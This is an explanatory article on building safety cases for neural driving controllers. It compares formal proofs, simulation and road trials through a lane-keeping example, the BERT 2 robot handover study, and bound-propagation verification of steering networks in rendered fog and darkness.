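# Combining proofs, simulation and road trials in safety arguments for neural driving controllers

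## Safety cases and learned driving controllers

An automated driving system is the set of sensors, computers and software that drives a vehicle without a human at the controls. Before it goes onto public roads, its developer has to persuade others, such as a regulator or the company's own management, that the vehicle is safe enough. No single test is enough to show this, so developers combine several kinds of evidence in a safety case, which is a written argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The evidence may include mathematical proofs about a model of the vehicle, computer simulations, and drives in the physical car.

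A growing share of driving software consists of trained neural networks. These are mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a computer tunes on example data. Nobody can tell from reading the weights how the car will behave, which complicates the safety case, especially its proofs.

### Claim, argument and evidence

Safety cases are older than automated cars. In 1989, according to *The Open Safety Case Framework*, rules for the British chemical industry required hazardous sites to produce a written report, called a safety case, arguing that their risks were under control. In *Assurance Through Safety Cases*, the self-driving company Aurora defines a safety case as arguing for safety only in "a specific application in a specific operating environment", and Koopman (2025) uses nearly the same words in *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*.

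The claim is a statement that could turn out false, such as "the car does not leave its lane". The evidence is what the developer can offer in support, such as a proof, a test report or a driving record. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, wanted safety cases to put more weight on the reasoning and the evidence. Whether a piece of evidence supports its claim is a separate judgement, and Schnelle, Favaro and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing a Safety Case*, set out a way to make it claim by claim.

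*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) drafts a safety case for SimLingo, a research network that drives a simulated car using camera images and written instructions. The top claim is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use. The stated context is that the system runs in the CARLA simulator, uses a camera as its sensor, and encounters other vehicles and pedestrians that behave randomly. The argument depends on the context about the simulator. The safety case splits the top claim into smaller ones, for instance that the system rejects dangerous instructions, and then into one for each situation (at an intersection, overtaking, reversing), until each is small enough for a piece of evidence to support.

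For a real car, the most important context is the operational design domain, which covers the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which an automated vehicle is meant to drive. A simple domain might be motorways in daylight, without snow, at up to 110 km/h. In a regulation text in EUR-Lex, the European Union's database of law, automated driving differs from driver assistance in that the system must manage every situation reasonably expected within its domain without further input from the driver. A safety case is easier to make for a narrow domain, but the car may still leave that domain, for example by driving into fog or onto an unmapped diversion. Koopman lists the question of who or what handles that departure among the special difficulties of autonomous systems.

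### Where a neural network sits in a car

Engineers have traditionally divided driving software into four modules. Perception turns sensor data into a list of objects and lane markings, prediction estimates where other road users will go, planning picks a path, and control converts the path into steering, braking and acceleration. Any of these modules can be a neural network. A neural controller here means a trained network whose output moves the car or chooses its manoeuvre, which includes planning and control networks. A perception network is not a neural controller, but its mistakes pass directly to the controller that follows it.

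An end-to-end network turns sensor data into driving commands or a planned path. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, that the term has become loose. PilotNet, the modern reference point from 2016, computed a steering angle directly from front-camera images. Many recent systems still compute recognisable intermediate results, such as objects or a map of free space, but count as end-to-end because their developers train the parts together for the final driving task.

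A neural controller's output is easier to check if it is a planned path rather than a bare steering command. A planned path is usually a series of points that a conventional controller then follows, and a second program can compare it with the edge of the road or the position of a cyclist. A steering command is hard to constrain because its effect depends on the car's speed and position at that instant.

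Production systems fall at different points on this range. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that Wayve, a British developer, trains a single model for the entire driving task, and that Tesla has replaced its older modular code with an end-to-end design. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, also trains its main model end to end, but according to its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the model represents objects and road elements explicitly, partly so that other software can validate the car's decisions. Waymo's head of onboard software told Axios, in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), that competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks, a view in which Waymo has a commercial interest.

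Wherever the controller sits, it works in a closed loop, because its actions move the car and so change what it senses next. Suppose a steering network errs slightly to the left. On a recorded drive the error has little effect, because the next image still comes from where the human driver was. In a moving car the next image comes from further left, and the car keeps drifting unless the network corrects itself. Guan and colleagues describe how a network that has learned from human driving can drift in this way into positions that were rare in its training data, where its errors compound until the car leaves the route or hits something. A good score on recordings (an open-loop test) is therefore weak evidence of how well the network will drive. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) compares open-loop simulation to stepping into a video replay, in which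 the traffic moves but does not react to the car.

### A controller that people can read

The lane-keeping controller in *Correctness Guarantees for the Composition of Lane Keeping and Adaptive Cruise Control* (Xu, Grizzle and colleagues, 2016) illustrates how hand-written control differs from learned control. It uses four quantities: the car's distance from the lane centre, its sideways speed, the angle between car and road, and the rate at which the car is turning. The basic steering law multiplies the deviation in each quantity by a fixed number. If the resulting command would risk taking the car outside the lane limits, a short calculation changes it as little as possible. An engineer can check on paper that a drift to the left produces steering to the right, and how strongly. The model of the car is equally explicit, with equations that include its mass (1,650 kg), the stiffness of its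 tyres and the distances from its axles to its centre of gravity.

The developer of a neural controller can inspect every trained weight, and the network is a definite function of its inputs. But it lacks a design in the engineer's sense, with parts that have known purposes and reasons for their values. In *Expanding the classical V-model for the development of complex systems incorporating AI*, Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) describe a change from mathematically explicit systems to implicit ones based on data. A controller is "readable" here if people can state from its design how it responds across a whole range of conditions, and can put that statement into a model.

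The kind of input also affects whether a safety requirement can be specified. For a planning network that receives positions and speeds, an engineer can at least write down a requirement, such as a minimum gap to the car ahead. Nobody has a formula for which arrays of pixels show a pedestrian. Bloomfield and colleagues made a similar distinction between vision networks, some of which may be intrinsically unverifiable for the properties that matter to vehicle safety, and other kinds, including planning networks, for which some properties can be formulated.

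Developers give up readable code because a lot of ordinary driving judgement is hard to write down as rules, and a network can learn some of it from examples. Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, conceded in a talk quoted by Understanding AI that the old modular code was much easier to debug, but said that "codifying human values was really difficult".

### Proof, simulation and trial

Formal verification proves mathematically that a model of a system has a stated property in every case the model allows. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) explains that such an exhaustive proof can establish that a bad behaviour never occurs, which testing and simulation cannot do however long they run. The proof is about the model, so it applies to the car only to the extent that the model is accurate.

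A simulation runs the driving software against a computer model of the vehicle, the road and the traffic. It can cover far more situations than physical driving, including dangerous ones, and test many requirements at once. But errors in the simulator can make an unsafe car look safe.

An assertion is a requirement written as code that checks a recorded or running drive and reports pass or fail. For example, under the British Highway Code, drivers should signal well before turning left. An assertion can test whether the indicator was on when the car passed a set point ahead of the junction. Assertions make it practical to judge thousands of simulated drives without a person watching each one.

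A field trial means driving the physical vehicle on a test track or public road. It has no modelling error, because the car, the tyres and the rain are real. But it provides evidence only about the conditions the car met. Schwammberger, Harper and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Formal Verification and Simulation-based Assertion Checking in a Corroborative V&V Process*, see this exchange of coverage for realism as the main trade-off between the three methods.

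### An example: the car does not leave its lane

The controller of Xu and colleagues can serve as the basis for a small safety case. The claim is that the car does not leave its lane, which they quantify as never being more than 0.9 metres from the lane centre.

The first support is a proof. It uses a function h of the four quantities above, built so that wherever h is zero or positive the car is inside its limits. The steering must always satisfy

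dh/dt ≥ −γh,

where γ is a positive constant. Well inside the limits h is large, and the condition lets it fall. At h = 0 the right-hand side is zero, so h can fall no further, and a car that starts with h at zero or above stays there. "h is at least zero" is then an invariant, a condition that, once true, stays true however long the system runs. The difficult part is to find an h for which a permitted steering angle always exists, and Xu and colleagues had a computer search for a suitable polynomial.

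The lane-keeping proof covers speeds from 15 to 30 metres per second (54 to 108 km/h), steering angles up to 0.06 radians (about 3.5 degrees), and roads that turn at up to 0.1 radians per second, which means bends with a radius of at least 150 metres at the lowest speed and 300 metres at the highest. These limits act as the proof's operational design domain. The proof assumes that the car stays within the speed range, which a companion proof about the cruise control establishes. The cruise-control proof in turn assumes that the car's sideways motion stays bounded.

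The second source of evidence is simulation. Xu and colleagues ran the controller in CarSim, a simulator widely used in the car industry, with a 16-degree-of-freedom vehicle model far more detailed than the equations in the proof. They reported one drive on a curved road with abrupt changes of curvature, and the car stayed within every limit. A developer would want thousands of such drives, with varied speeds, loads and road surfaces, and an assertion that checks the 0.9-metre limit at every time step.

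The example for the third support has to be hypothetical, because Xu and colleagues ran only a preliminary test on small laboratory robots. They left tests on a full-sized car, the validation of their models and the effect of sensor errors for later. Suppose a developer drives the finished car for several thousand kilometres on motorways, measures its position in the lane throughout, and records no excursion.

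| Evidence | What it supports | Assumptions under it |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | The modelled car stays within 0.9 m of the lane centre, for every speed, bend and starting state in the stated ranges | The equations describe the real car closely enough; the controller receives accurate measurements; the software on board computes the steering law in the proof |
| Simulations | A more detailed model of the car stays in its lane in every drive on the list | The simulator reproduces vehicle, road and sensors well enough; the list includes the difficult cases; the assertion expresses the claim correctly |
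| Road trials | The physical car stayed in its lane on the roads and days of the trial | Later driving resembles the trial; the software on sale is the software on trial; the instruments measure lane position correctly |

Combining formal proof, simulation and physical testing is mainly a research method. It comes from robotics, where *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (2016) combined proofs about a model, simulation and experiments with a real robot. Schwammberger and colleagues proposed the method for cars in what they call a vision paper, which covers combining proof with simulation and leaves physical testing for future work.

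Production practice relies on simulation, road testing and audits. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that the first global rules for automated driving were adopted in June 2026. The rules require a safety case supported by virtual, track and real-world tests, and the summary on GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) page does not list formal proof among the rules' pillars. Waymo also cites simulation, closed-course testing and more than 200 million driverless miles. Ullrich and colleagues found in 2024 that Tesla gave no information about its safety argument for moving software from silent testing in customers' cars to actual operation.

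*On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025) reports a small survey of 34 developers of autonomous systems, not all of them in the car industry. When asked how they checked autonomous functions, they named simulation-based testing most often (20%). Automated model analysis, the closest category to formal verification, came last (3%).

We can replace the steering law of Xu and colleagues with a trained network that turns camera images into steering angles, and keep the claim, the simulator and the test route the same. Which steps of the example argument depended on a readable controller?

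## How proof, simulation and trials are made to check one another

In the lane-keeping example, the proof, the simulations and the road trials each rested on their own assumptions, some of which another method can test. If the equations in the proof describe the car badly, a more detailed simulator may reveal the error, and if the simulator's tyres grip too well, a test track may reveal that. Corroborative verification and validation is a method for organising this cross-checking. (Verification means checking a system against its written requirements, and validation means checking that it does its job in the real world.) Matt Webster and colleagues set out the method in *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* and tried it on a robot that hands a table leg to a person. The robot ran ordinary program code, so the people who built the formal model knew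 how it made its decisions.

### Three models of one system

Proof, simulation and trials each need a system to examine and a requirement to check it against. The formal model, the simulator and the physical robot are three versions of the same system, and each requirement also has three versions.

| Method | What it examines | Form of the requirement | Coverage | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal verification | A formal model: the states the system can be in and the permitted steps between them | A logical formula | Every run the model allows | Lowest, with most of the physics left out |
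| Simulation | A simulator, which can run the real control code | An assertion | A sample of runs, often hundreds or more | Intermediate |
| Physical trials | The real machine | A written sentence, which people judge from observation and logs | Few runs | Highest |

Coverage and realism are hard to combine, mainly because resources are limited. Webster and colleagues used a model checker, a program that explores every state a model can reach. Added detail can multiply the number of states, so the model has to be small. A simulator can include the physics because it doesn't have to visit every state. Trials take people, equipment and time, so few can be run. In *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment*, Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues (2022) compare the same three approaches for cars and rank them in the same order. They add that formal methods achieve high coverage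 only if the model is a proper abstraction of the vehicle.

Stating the requirements involves a similar compromise. A formula has one exact meaning but can refer only to quantities in the formal model. Requirements about anything else, such as whether the user was satisfied, have to be written in ordinary language, which two observers may read differently.

When two methods give different answers about the same requirement, the engineers look for the cause, which may be an error in one of the system models, a bad translation of the requirement, or a fault in the tools. They correct it and rerun the checks, in whatever order seems useful, until the answers agree or the resources run out. If full agreement is not possible, Webster's team suggests keeping the statement that all the methods support. For example, reliability estimates of 92%, 98% and 93% would support "at least 92%", although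 that is safe only if the lowest estimate is not too high.

### The table-leg handover

The robot, BERT 2, has a humanoid upper body. It picks up the table leg, holds it out and announces that it is ready. The person replies, looks at the leg and pulls gently. BERT 2 then uses its sensors to check that the person is looking at the leg, has a hand on it and is pulling. If all three conditions hold within a time limit, the robot lets go; otherwise it keeps hold. Webster and colleagues set success-rate thresholds of 95% for a hypothetical factory and 60% for a research laboratory.

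They started with the formal model, about 300 lines of code for PRISM, a model checker that computes the probability of an outcome over all of a model's possible runs. They had no measurements yet, so they guessed that each sensor was right 95% of the time, and they assumed a person who always looks, holds and pulls correctly. The computed probability of success was 0.999995. It was so high because a wrong reading only delayed the modelled robot, which could read its sensors again and again. The handover failed only if 100 seconds ran out first.

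The simulator ran the robot's real control code with simulated gravity and friction, and the robot sometimes dropped the leg. The formal model did not include that possibility. The original assertion could not have detected these drops either, because it started checking only after the sensors had reported no problems. The team rewrote the assertion to start checking when the robot grasped the leg. Under the new assertion, 80 of 100 simulated handovers succeeded.

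The formal model implied that the robot never dropped the leg, but in the simulator it dropped the leg about one time in five. To resolve this disagreement, the team had the real BERT 2 grasp and carry the leg 100 times. It dropped the leg three times, so both models were wrong.

Ten volunteers then did ten handovers each. Eight had a background in robotics, and all had practised until they completed the task three times in a row. These trials represented the study's typical use case, in which the person knows the robot and wants the handover to work. Of the 100 handovers, 88 succeeded. The robot lost its grip in two of the failures, did not detect the person's pull in seven, and mislocated the person's hand in three.

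Webster's team next tuned the simulator to these results. They replaced placeholder values for weights, materials and joint limits with more realistic estimates. They made the simulated motion tracker lose the leg in 3.1% of readings, as in the trials. They also lowered the gentlest simulated pull from 5 newtons to 1, a value chosen by trial and error to bring the rate of missed pulls close to the observed rate. In the tuned simulator, 439 of 500 handovers succeeded (87.8%).

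One of the 500 runs failed for a reason nobody had considered. The robot's control code timed out while trying to reach the motion-planning module, and the program crashed because the programmers had written nothing to handle that error. If the fault occurs once in 500 handovers, 100 trials have about an 82% chance of missing it. The fault may be an artefact of the computer load during simulation, but further trials could not completely rule out the fault, so the team treated it as real.

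The team needed several attempts to correct the formal model. They first replaced the guessed sensor reliabilities with the measured ones, but the predicted success rate stayed at almost 100%. The trials had measured how often a sensor failed per handover, whereas the model applied that rate to every reading and let the robot try again. The team therefore allowed each sensor only one reading per handover, and the success rate fell to 90.0%. Adding the 2% rate of grip failures lowered it to 88.2%, and adding the software crash lowered it to 88.0%. All three methods now showed that BERT 2 met the laboratory's 60% requirement but not the factory's 95%.

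The team could not write three of the other seven requirements as formulas, because the formal model contained no speeds, distances or proximity sensor. Under these requirements, the robot must not close its hand when the person is too close, it must start at restricted speed, and its hand must move at less than 250 millimetres per second within 10 centimetres of the person. The team could in principle have added such details, but the model might then have become too big to check. These three requirements are also the ones that most resemble road safety, where speed and distance matter in almost every rule.

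Simulation also had gaps. The simulated person and robot never came within 10 centimetres of each other, so the assertion about hand speed was never triggered, and the only evidence for that requirement came from the physical trials. The trials did not test the rule that the robot must not let go when the person is not ready, because every volunteer was ready every time.

One disagreement between the trials and the simulations came from how a requirement was translated into an assertion. The robot was required to hand over the leg when the person was ready, and it failed to do so in 10 of 98 cases in the trials but in none of 446 in simulation. The assertion interpreted "the person is ready" as "the sensors report that the person is ready", so it could not detect a sensor error. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), a report from a workshop of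 researchers and practitioners, includes among its open questions about combining methods how engineers can be sure that different techniques are checking the same property.

### How much independent support is left

The final success rates of 88.0%, 87.8% and 88.0% look like three witnesses telling the same story. But the team had adjusted both models to the trials before comparing them with the trials. The formal result is simply a product of rates that went into the model:

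(91/98) × (95/98) × 0.98 × 0.998 ≈ 0.880

The first two factors are the shares of handovers in which the robot registered the pull and located the hand correctly. The third is the share without a grip failure, and the fourth is the share without the software crash. Given these inputs and a model in which each fault occurs independently, the result had to be close to 88%. Including the crash moved the figure from 88.2% to 88.0%, which improved the agreement only by coincidence, because the crash never happened in the trials.

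The simulator's results could more easily have differed from the trials, because it still had to reproduce the physics of the grip. Its separate failure rates match the trials less well than its total. The simulated rate was 4.2% for misjudging the hand's position (3.1% in the trials) and 6.5% for missing the pull (7.1% in the trials). Because the first rate was too high and the second too low, the errors partly cancelled out in the total. Webster and colleagues acknowledge that the close match in the total overstates the simulator's accuracy.

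The small sample also adds uncertainty, which the team says can be expressed with the modified Wald method. For 88 successes in 100, that method gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 80% to 93%, though it treats the handovers as independent and only ten people took part. Agreement to within a fifth of a percentage point therefore means little. The interval also lies above the laboratory requirement of 60% and below the factory requirement of 95%, so the trials alone were enough to pass the first and fail the second. The team concedes that the trials alone would have given a similar success rate, but argues that agreement with the models gives more confidence in it. That extra confidence seems small for the success rate itself.

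The stronger evidence for the method comes from results that nobody had tuned. Simulation showed, before any trial did, that the robot could drop the leg, and the hardware confirmed this, though at a much lower rate. BERT 2 also sometimes broke its speed limit when it reset itself, in 63 of 500 simulations and 20 of 98 trials. (The study's text gives 78 violations in the trials, but its table of results shows 78 passes and 20 failures.) The software crash is also evidence for the method, because simulation found something that the trials had missed. The method was good at finding faults and gaps in the models, but much weaker at confirming numerical results.

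A later study of robot swarms involved less tuning, and its results agreed less closely. In *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, by Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024), five robots fetched items in a mock cloakroom, where no robot was allowed into a zone in front of the fire exit. There was a robot in the forbidden zone for an average of 46 seconds in ten detailed simulations of 200 seconds, and 73 seconds in five trials with real robots. The averages are far apart, but both methods showed that the swarm broke the rule, and the trial results could have contradicted the simulations. The team filled the formal model with data from the simulations, so its agreement with them adds little evidence, and errors in the simulator carry over into the proof.

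The handover study would have benefited from a fresh test after tuning, with new volunteers who pulled differently or a heavier table leg, to show whether the corrected models could predict new results. Webster's team warns that failure rates measured under one set of conditions may not hold under another. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026) takes a similar precaution with end-to-end steering networks, where it aims for a proof about single camera frames whose result matches that of a full simulated drive. The calculation needs a value for how long a steering error lasts before the car corrects it or leaves its lane. The study used the value from the highway on an urban main road without refitting it.

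### From a table leg to a car

The 2022 proposal by Schwammberger and colleagues for automated vehicles works out only the connection between proof and simulation. The formal side combines a spatial traffic logic, a formal language for describing where vehicles are on the road, with proofs about the decisions of the software agent that drives. The simulation side uses assertions, some derived from traffic rules.

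The proposal also distinguishes two meanings of corroboration. In the everyday sense, pieces of evidence corroborate one another when they agree. In the philosopher Karl Popper's stricter sense, a claim is corroborated to the extent that it has survived serious attempts to refute it. The final handover figures corroborate one another in the everyday sense, but hardly in Popper's, because the team had adjusted the models until the figures matched. The first round, which refuted the prediction of nearly 100% success, was a better test by his standard because the prediction could fail.

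In Popper's sense, a thousand easy drives that agree with a proof add little support for it. Schwammberger and colleagues want simulations to test the assumptions the proof depends on, where a disagreement is most likely to show up. For the lane-keeping controller, that could mean driving a simulated car at the highest speed and on the tightest bends the proof covers, with worn tyres or a delayed sensor signal.

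*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) checks simulated drives against a formal model of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of mathematical rules for keeping safe distances between cars. It turns the model into a monitor, a small program that compares the state of the traffic before and after each step and raises a flag whenever the model does not allow the change. A flag may mean that the control software is wrong or that the model is, and the engineers then have to find out which.

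Another approach is to generate the scenarios with the model checker. Webster's team did this for some of their simulated handovers. *Automatic Generation of Scenarios for System-level Simulation-based Verification of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023) did it for a car whose driving software contained AI models. The model checker produced all 144 intended traffic scenarios, but only 81 could be reproduced in the CARLA simulator. One main cause was the simulator's vehicle data. Some cars in CARLA accelerated at up to 12 metres per second squared, faster than a falling object, and other cars in the scene sometimes crashed into each other while changing lanes. The other main cause was that the formal model did not fully represent the AI-driven car's behaviour.

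*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) examines two neural controllers that had driven flawlessly in simulation. Formal analysis with KeYmaera X, a program for proving properties of systems that combine software with physical motion, revealed numerous counterexamples, meaning specific situations in which a controller violates its requirement. The study traces many of these to the simulator, for instance to how it models other drivers or picks starting positions, and concludes that this simulator is not a reliable basis for training safe controllers.

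The study assumed throughout that the formal model was right, but notes that this will not always be justified. It even changed the network's available actions, and raises the question of whether it should have built a different formal model instead. A written specification supported this choice, but other projects may not have one. The handover study could settle such a dispute by running the hardware, which showed that neither model was right. Without a physical trial, a disagreement between two models can show that at least one is wrong, but not which.

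Nobody seems to have published work since 2022 that uses proof, simulation and trials together to check one another for a road vehicle. *Towards a Digital Highway Code* (2022) translated traffic rules into timed automata (diagrams of states and transitions with clocks attached), but had not yet verified driving agents that follow those rules. Farrell and colleagues say the open problem for the handover study is scaling up beyond "narrowly defined collaborative tasks". Their survey of case studies also includes a research programme on automated driving, but lists only abstract models and logical analysis for it, with no physical trials. According to the survey, machine learning is "not central" to either project.

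### What a trained network removes

In the handover study, the team made every correction to the formal model by editing a rule they could identify. The model had no grip failures, so they added a line for them. It let the sensors attempt readings too often, so they changed the condition for taking a reading. The final version had only 15,623 states, and the slowest reported check took under a minute. The model could be this small because the team knew from the robot's design that whether it let go depended on three yes-or-no conditions, so they could ignore almost everything else.

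Engineers can still do part of this when the controller is a neural network. They can correct the equations for the tyres, the delay in the brakes or the behaviour of other traffic, because those parts of the model describe the world outside the network. But they no longer have a readable controller, because nobody can write down the equivalent of "let go if all three conditions hold" for a network that steers from camera images.

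A developer could write a simplified formal model of the network by hand. A proof about the model applies to the car only where the two behave alike, and the 63 scenarios that could not be reproduced in CARLA give some idea of how much they can differ. The developer could instead build the model from simulation data, as Abeywickrama's team did for their swarm. But a model built that way can do little to check the simulator, and checking the simulator was the reason for having a separate model.

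Engineers can also prove properties of the network itself, because its weights are known exactly. This avoids the stand-in, but a counterexample no longer leads to a rule that an engineer can edit. The usual remedy is to retrain the network, which can alter its behaviour in situations unrelated to the fault. Zhao and colleagues list easy re-checking among the advantages of formal methods, because a small change to the controller often needs only a small change to the proof. Retraining may not keep the change small. Zhao and colleagues also leave open whether every software update should trigger a new round of regression tests, which check that things that used to work still do.

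A road trial may also be unable to check a proof directly. *Testing Between the Test Cases* covers a range of images between a clear camera frame and a degraded one from exactly the same camera position. CARLA can render such a pair, but a real drive cannot supply one. A trial in bad weather can test whether the car stays in its lane, but it cannot recreate the set of images that the proof covers.

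## What a proof about a neural network covers

A proof about a trained network uses the network's weights to calculate limits that its output cannot pass for any input in a given set, such as every image between a clear camera frame and a foggy one. These limits are called local bounds. The proof guarantees them only for that set, so they may not hold for an image outside it, even one that looks almost the same as an image inside.

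### Pushing a range through the layers

The usual way to obtain a limit on a network's output is bound propagation. Many networks alternate between computing weighted sums of the incoming numbers and applying a simple function to each sum. That function is often the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Bound propagation replaces each number with a range and carries the ranges through the layers. Where the exact range is hard to compute, it uses a larger one, so the output range may be too wide but never too narrow.

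The procedure is easy to follow on a tiny network with one input s, which can be anything from 0 to 1:

y = 1 − ReLU(2s − 1) − ReLU(1 − 2s)

The output is 0 at both ends of the range and 1 in the middle, at s = 0.5. Someone who tested only the two ends might conclude that the output is always 0.

With plain intervals, 2s − 1 and 1 − 2s each lie in [−1, 1], and after the ReLUs each lies in [0, 1]. Subtracting both from 1 puts y in [−1, 1]. The true range is [0, 1], because one of the ReLU terms is always zero and so at most 1 is subtracted. The plain interval bound is wider because it treats the two terms as independent, although both depend on the same s.

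One remedy is to split the input range. For s between 0 and 0.5, the first ReLU term is 0 and the second lies in [0, 1], so y lies in [0, 1]. In the upper half, the terms swap roles and y has the same range, so the combined bound of [0, 1] is exact.

A family of methods called CROWN avoids much of the loss by bounding each ReLU with straight lines instead of fixed numbers. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, give the lines for a ReLU whose input z runs from a negative number l to a positive number u:

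αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1

In the tiny network, the two upper lines are s and 1 − s. The s terms cancel, so y is at least 1 − s − (1 − s) = 0. Setting α to 0 for both terms gives an upper limit of 1, so this method finds the exact range without splitting. A bad choice of slopes would loosen the bounds. For example, setting α to 1 for the first term and 0 for the second raises the upper limit to 2. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, adjusts the slopes automatically and splits the problem where the bounds are still too loose.

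Splitting takes much more computation when there are many inputs. Halving the range of each of n inputs produces 2ⁿ pieces, and even a colour image of 84 by 28 pixels has 7,056 input values. For larger networks, verifiers can split on the ReLUs instead, treating positive and negative sums as separate cases. If a verifier runs out of time, it returns "unknown", which is not evidence of a fault. Plain intervals could not prove that the tiny network's output stays above −0.5, although it does.

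### Describing fog, night and pedestrians

Research on image networks mostly uses a ball as its input set, meaning all images that differ from a reference image by at most a small amount. A ball is mathematically convenient but models weather poorly. Suppose that at night the brightness of a lane marking falls from 0.9 to 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1. A ball in which every pixel may vary independently needs a radius of at least 0.7 to include the night image. It also includes images in which the marking has vanished, moved sideways or disappeared under random speckle. No useful steering network could give steady output over all of these images, so a failed proof would provide no information about night driving. A common radius is 1/255, one step on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, and a ball of that size around a daytime image contains no images that resemble night.

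Some researchers use input sets with a physical meaning, but these can be tiny. One benchmark for indoor robots covers every image a camera could take while moving by about a hundredth of a millimetre, or turning by 0.00025 degrees.

The required output is also hard to state, because nobody can write "this is a pedestrian" as a condition on pixels. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) sets out the usual requirement, which is that every image in the ball must get the same label as the reference image. If the network mistakes the pedestrian in the reference image for a lamp post, the proof can still succeed, and it then guarantees the same mistake throughout the ball. Even when the label is correct, the proof covers only the ball around one photograph of one person, so a person in a different coat or two metres further left needs another proof.

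Putting an image generator in front of the network partly avoids the need to specify conditions on pixels. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes one such benchmark. The generator turns a distance to the vehicle ahead, plus four numbers that vary the scene, into a camera image, and a second network estimates the distance from that image. The verifier can then check the estimate against the original distance. But the proof covers only images that the generator produces, so somebody still has to show that real camera images resemble them.

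The problem is much smaller for networks whose inputs are physical quantities. ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft on turns to avoid collisions, takes five numbers describing the positions and motion of the aircraft. Engineers have written ten requirements for it. A proof about a car's planning network would also assume that the positions and speeds fed to the network are correct.

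### Four steering networks in fog and darkness

*Testing Between the Test Cases*, by Menuka Ghalan, Charles Rodgers and Zachary Asher of Western Michigan University, replaces the ball with a set built from rendered weather. All driving took place in the CARLA simulator, where a network steered the car using one front camera and a conventional controller held the speed at 32 km/h.

The team trained two networks for a highway, with 5,152 and 15,456 ReLUs, and two for an urban main road, with 50,944 and 101,888. The smaller network of each pair learned from clear conditions only, and the larger one from clear conditions, fog, night and low sun. With low sun, the whole urban road lies in the shadow of the terrain. Each network is a "student" trained to imitate another network, its teacher. The team verified only the students, because bound propagation takes more computation on larger networks.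 The results therefore do not apply to the teachers.

At regular points along the road, the team rendered a clear image and a degraded image from the same camera position, and defined every blend of the two:

x(s) = x_clear + s(x_degraded − x_clear), with s from 0 to 1

Because only the strength s varies, the verifier handles one unknown number per position instead of thousands of pixels. The team split the range of s into 16 intervals and used CROWN to bound the network's output on each. It had earlier tried a standard fog formula that reproduced CARLA's fog images fairly well, but dropped it because the network reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog than to the rendered fog. Rain was also unsuitable, because CARLA draws it partly at random.

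The safety limit starts from the lane. The lane is 3.5 metres wide and the car 2.164 metres, which leaves 0.668 metres on either side of a centred car. A constant steering error Δδ pushes the car sideways by

v²T²Δδ / (2L)

after T seconds, where v is the speed and L the distance between the axles. The team set T to 1.85 seconds, its estimate of how long a steering error lasts. An error of about 0.84 degrees would then use up the 0.668 metres.

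For each position, the verifier calculates how far the blend can move the steering from the angle the same network outputs for the clear image. It then averages these deviations over the route. The network passes if the average stays within 0.84 degrees for every possible combination of strengths, one per position. The urban road has 133 positions, so testing only ten strengths at each would mean 10¹³³ combinations. The verifier's calculation took minutes on one graphics processor.

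The team also drove three laps for each combination of network and condition. The table leaves out the clear condition, where the deviation is zero by definition.

| Road | Training conditions | Tested in | Simulated laps (largest distance from lane centre) | Proof succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | Clear only | Fog | Stayed in lane (0.40 m) | Yes |
| Highway | Clear only | Night | Left lane | No |
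| Highway | Clear only | Low sun | Left lane | No |
| Highway | All four | Fog | Stayed in lane (0.11 m) | Yes |
| Highway | All four | Night | Stayed in lane (0.26 m) | Yes |
| Highway | All four | Low sun | Stayed in lane (0.16 m) | Yes |
| Urban | Clear only | Fog | Left lane | No |
| Urban | Clear only | Night | Left lane | No |
| Urban | Clear only | Low sun | Left lane | No |
| Urban | All four | Fog | Stayed in lane (0.59 m) | No |
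| Urban | All four | Night | Stayed in lane (0.30 m) | No |
| Urban | All four | Low sun | Stayed in lane (0.67 m) | Yes |

The proofs and the laps agree in ten of the twelve cases. In the other two, the largest of the four networks drove cleanly, in fog and at night, but failed the proof. No single strength of either condition along the whole road pushes its average steering past the limit, but some combinations do, such as heavier fog at one position and lighter fog at the next. These combinations push it to 1.18 times the limit in fog and 1.21 times at night. The team found actual combinations that do this, so the failed proofs are not an effect of loose bounds. It is less clear whether such combinations matter on a road. Real fog is patchy, but these patches would have to change every 14 metres or so and always push the steering the same way.

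The urban network trained only on clear conditions deviates more at intermediate strengths of fog and low sun than at full strength. At full strength, its average deviation is 0.69 of the limit in fog and 0.37 in low sun, so it would have passed in both conditions if only full strength had been checked. But the average deviation reaches 1.01 times the limit in fog at s = 0.41, and 1.87 times in low sun at s = 0.60. The tiny network showed the same effect, with an output of 0 at both ends of the range and 1 in the middle.

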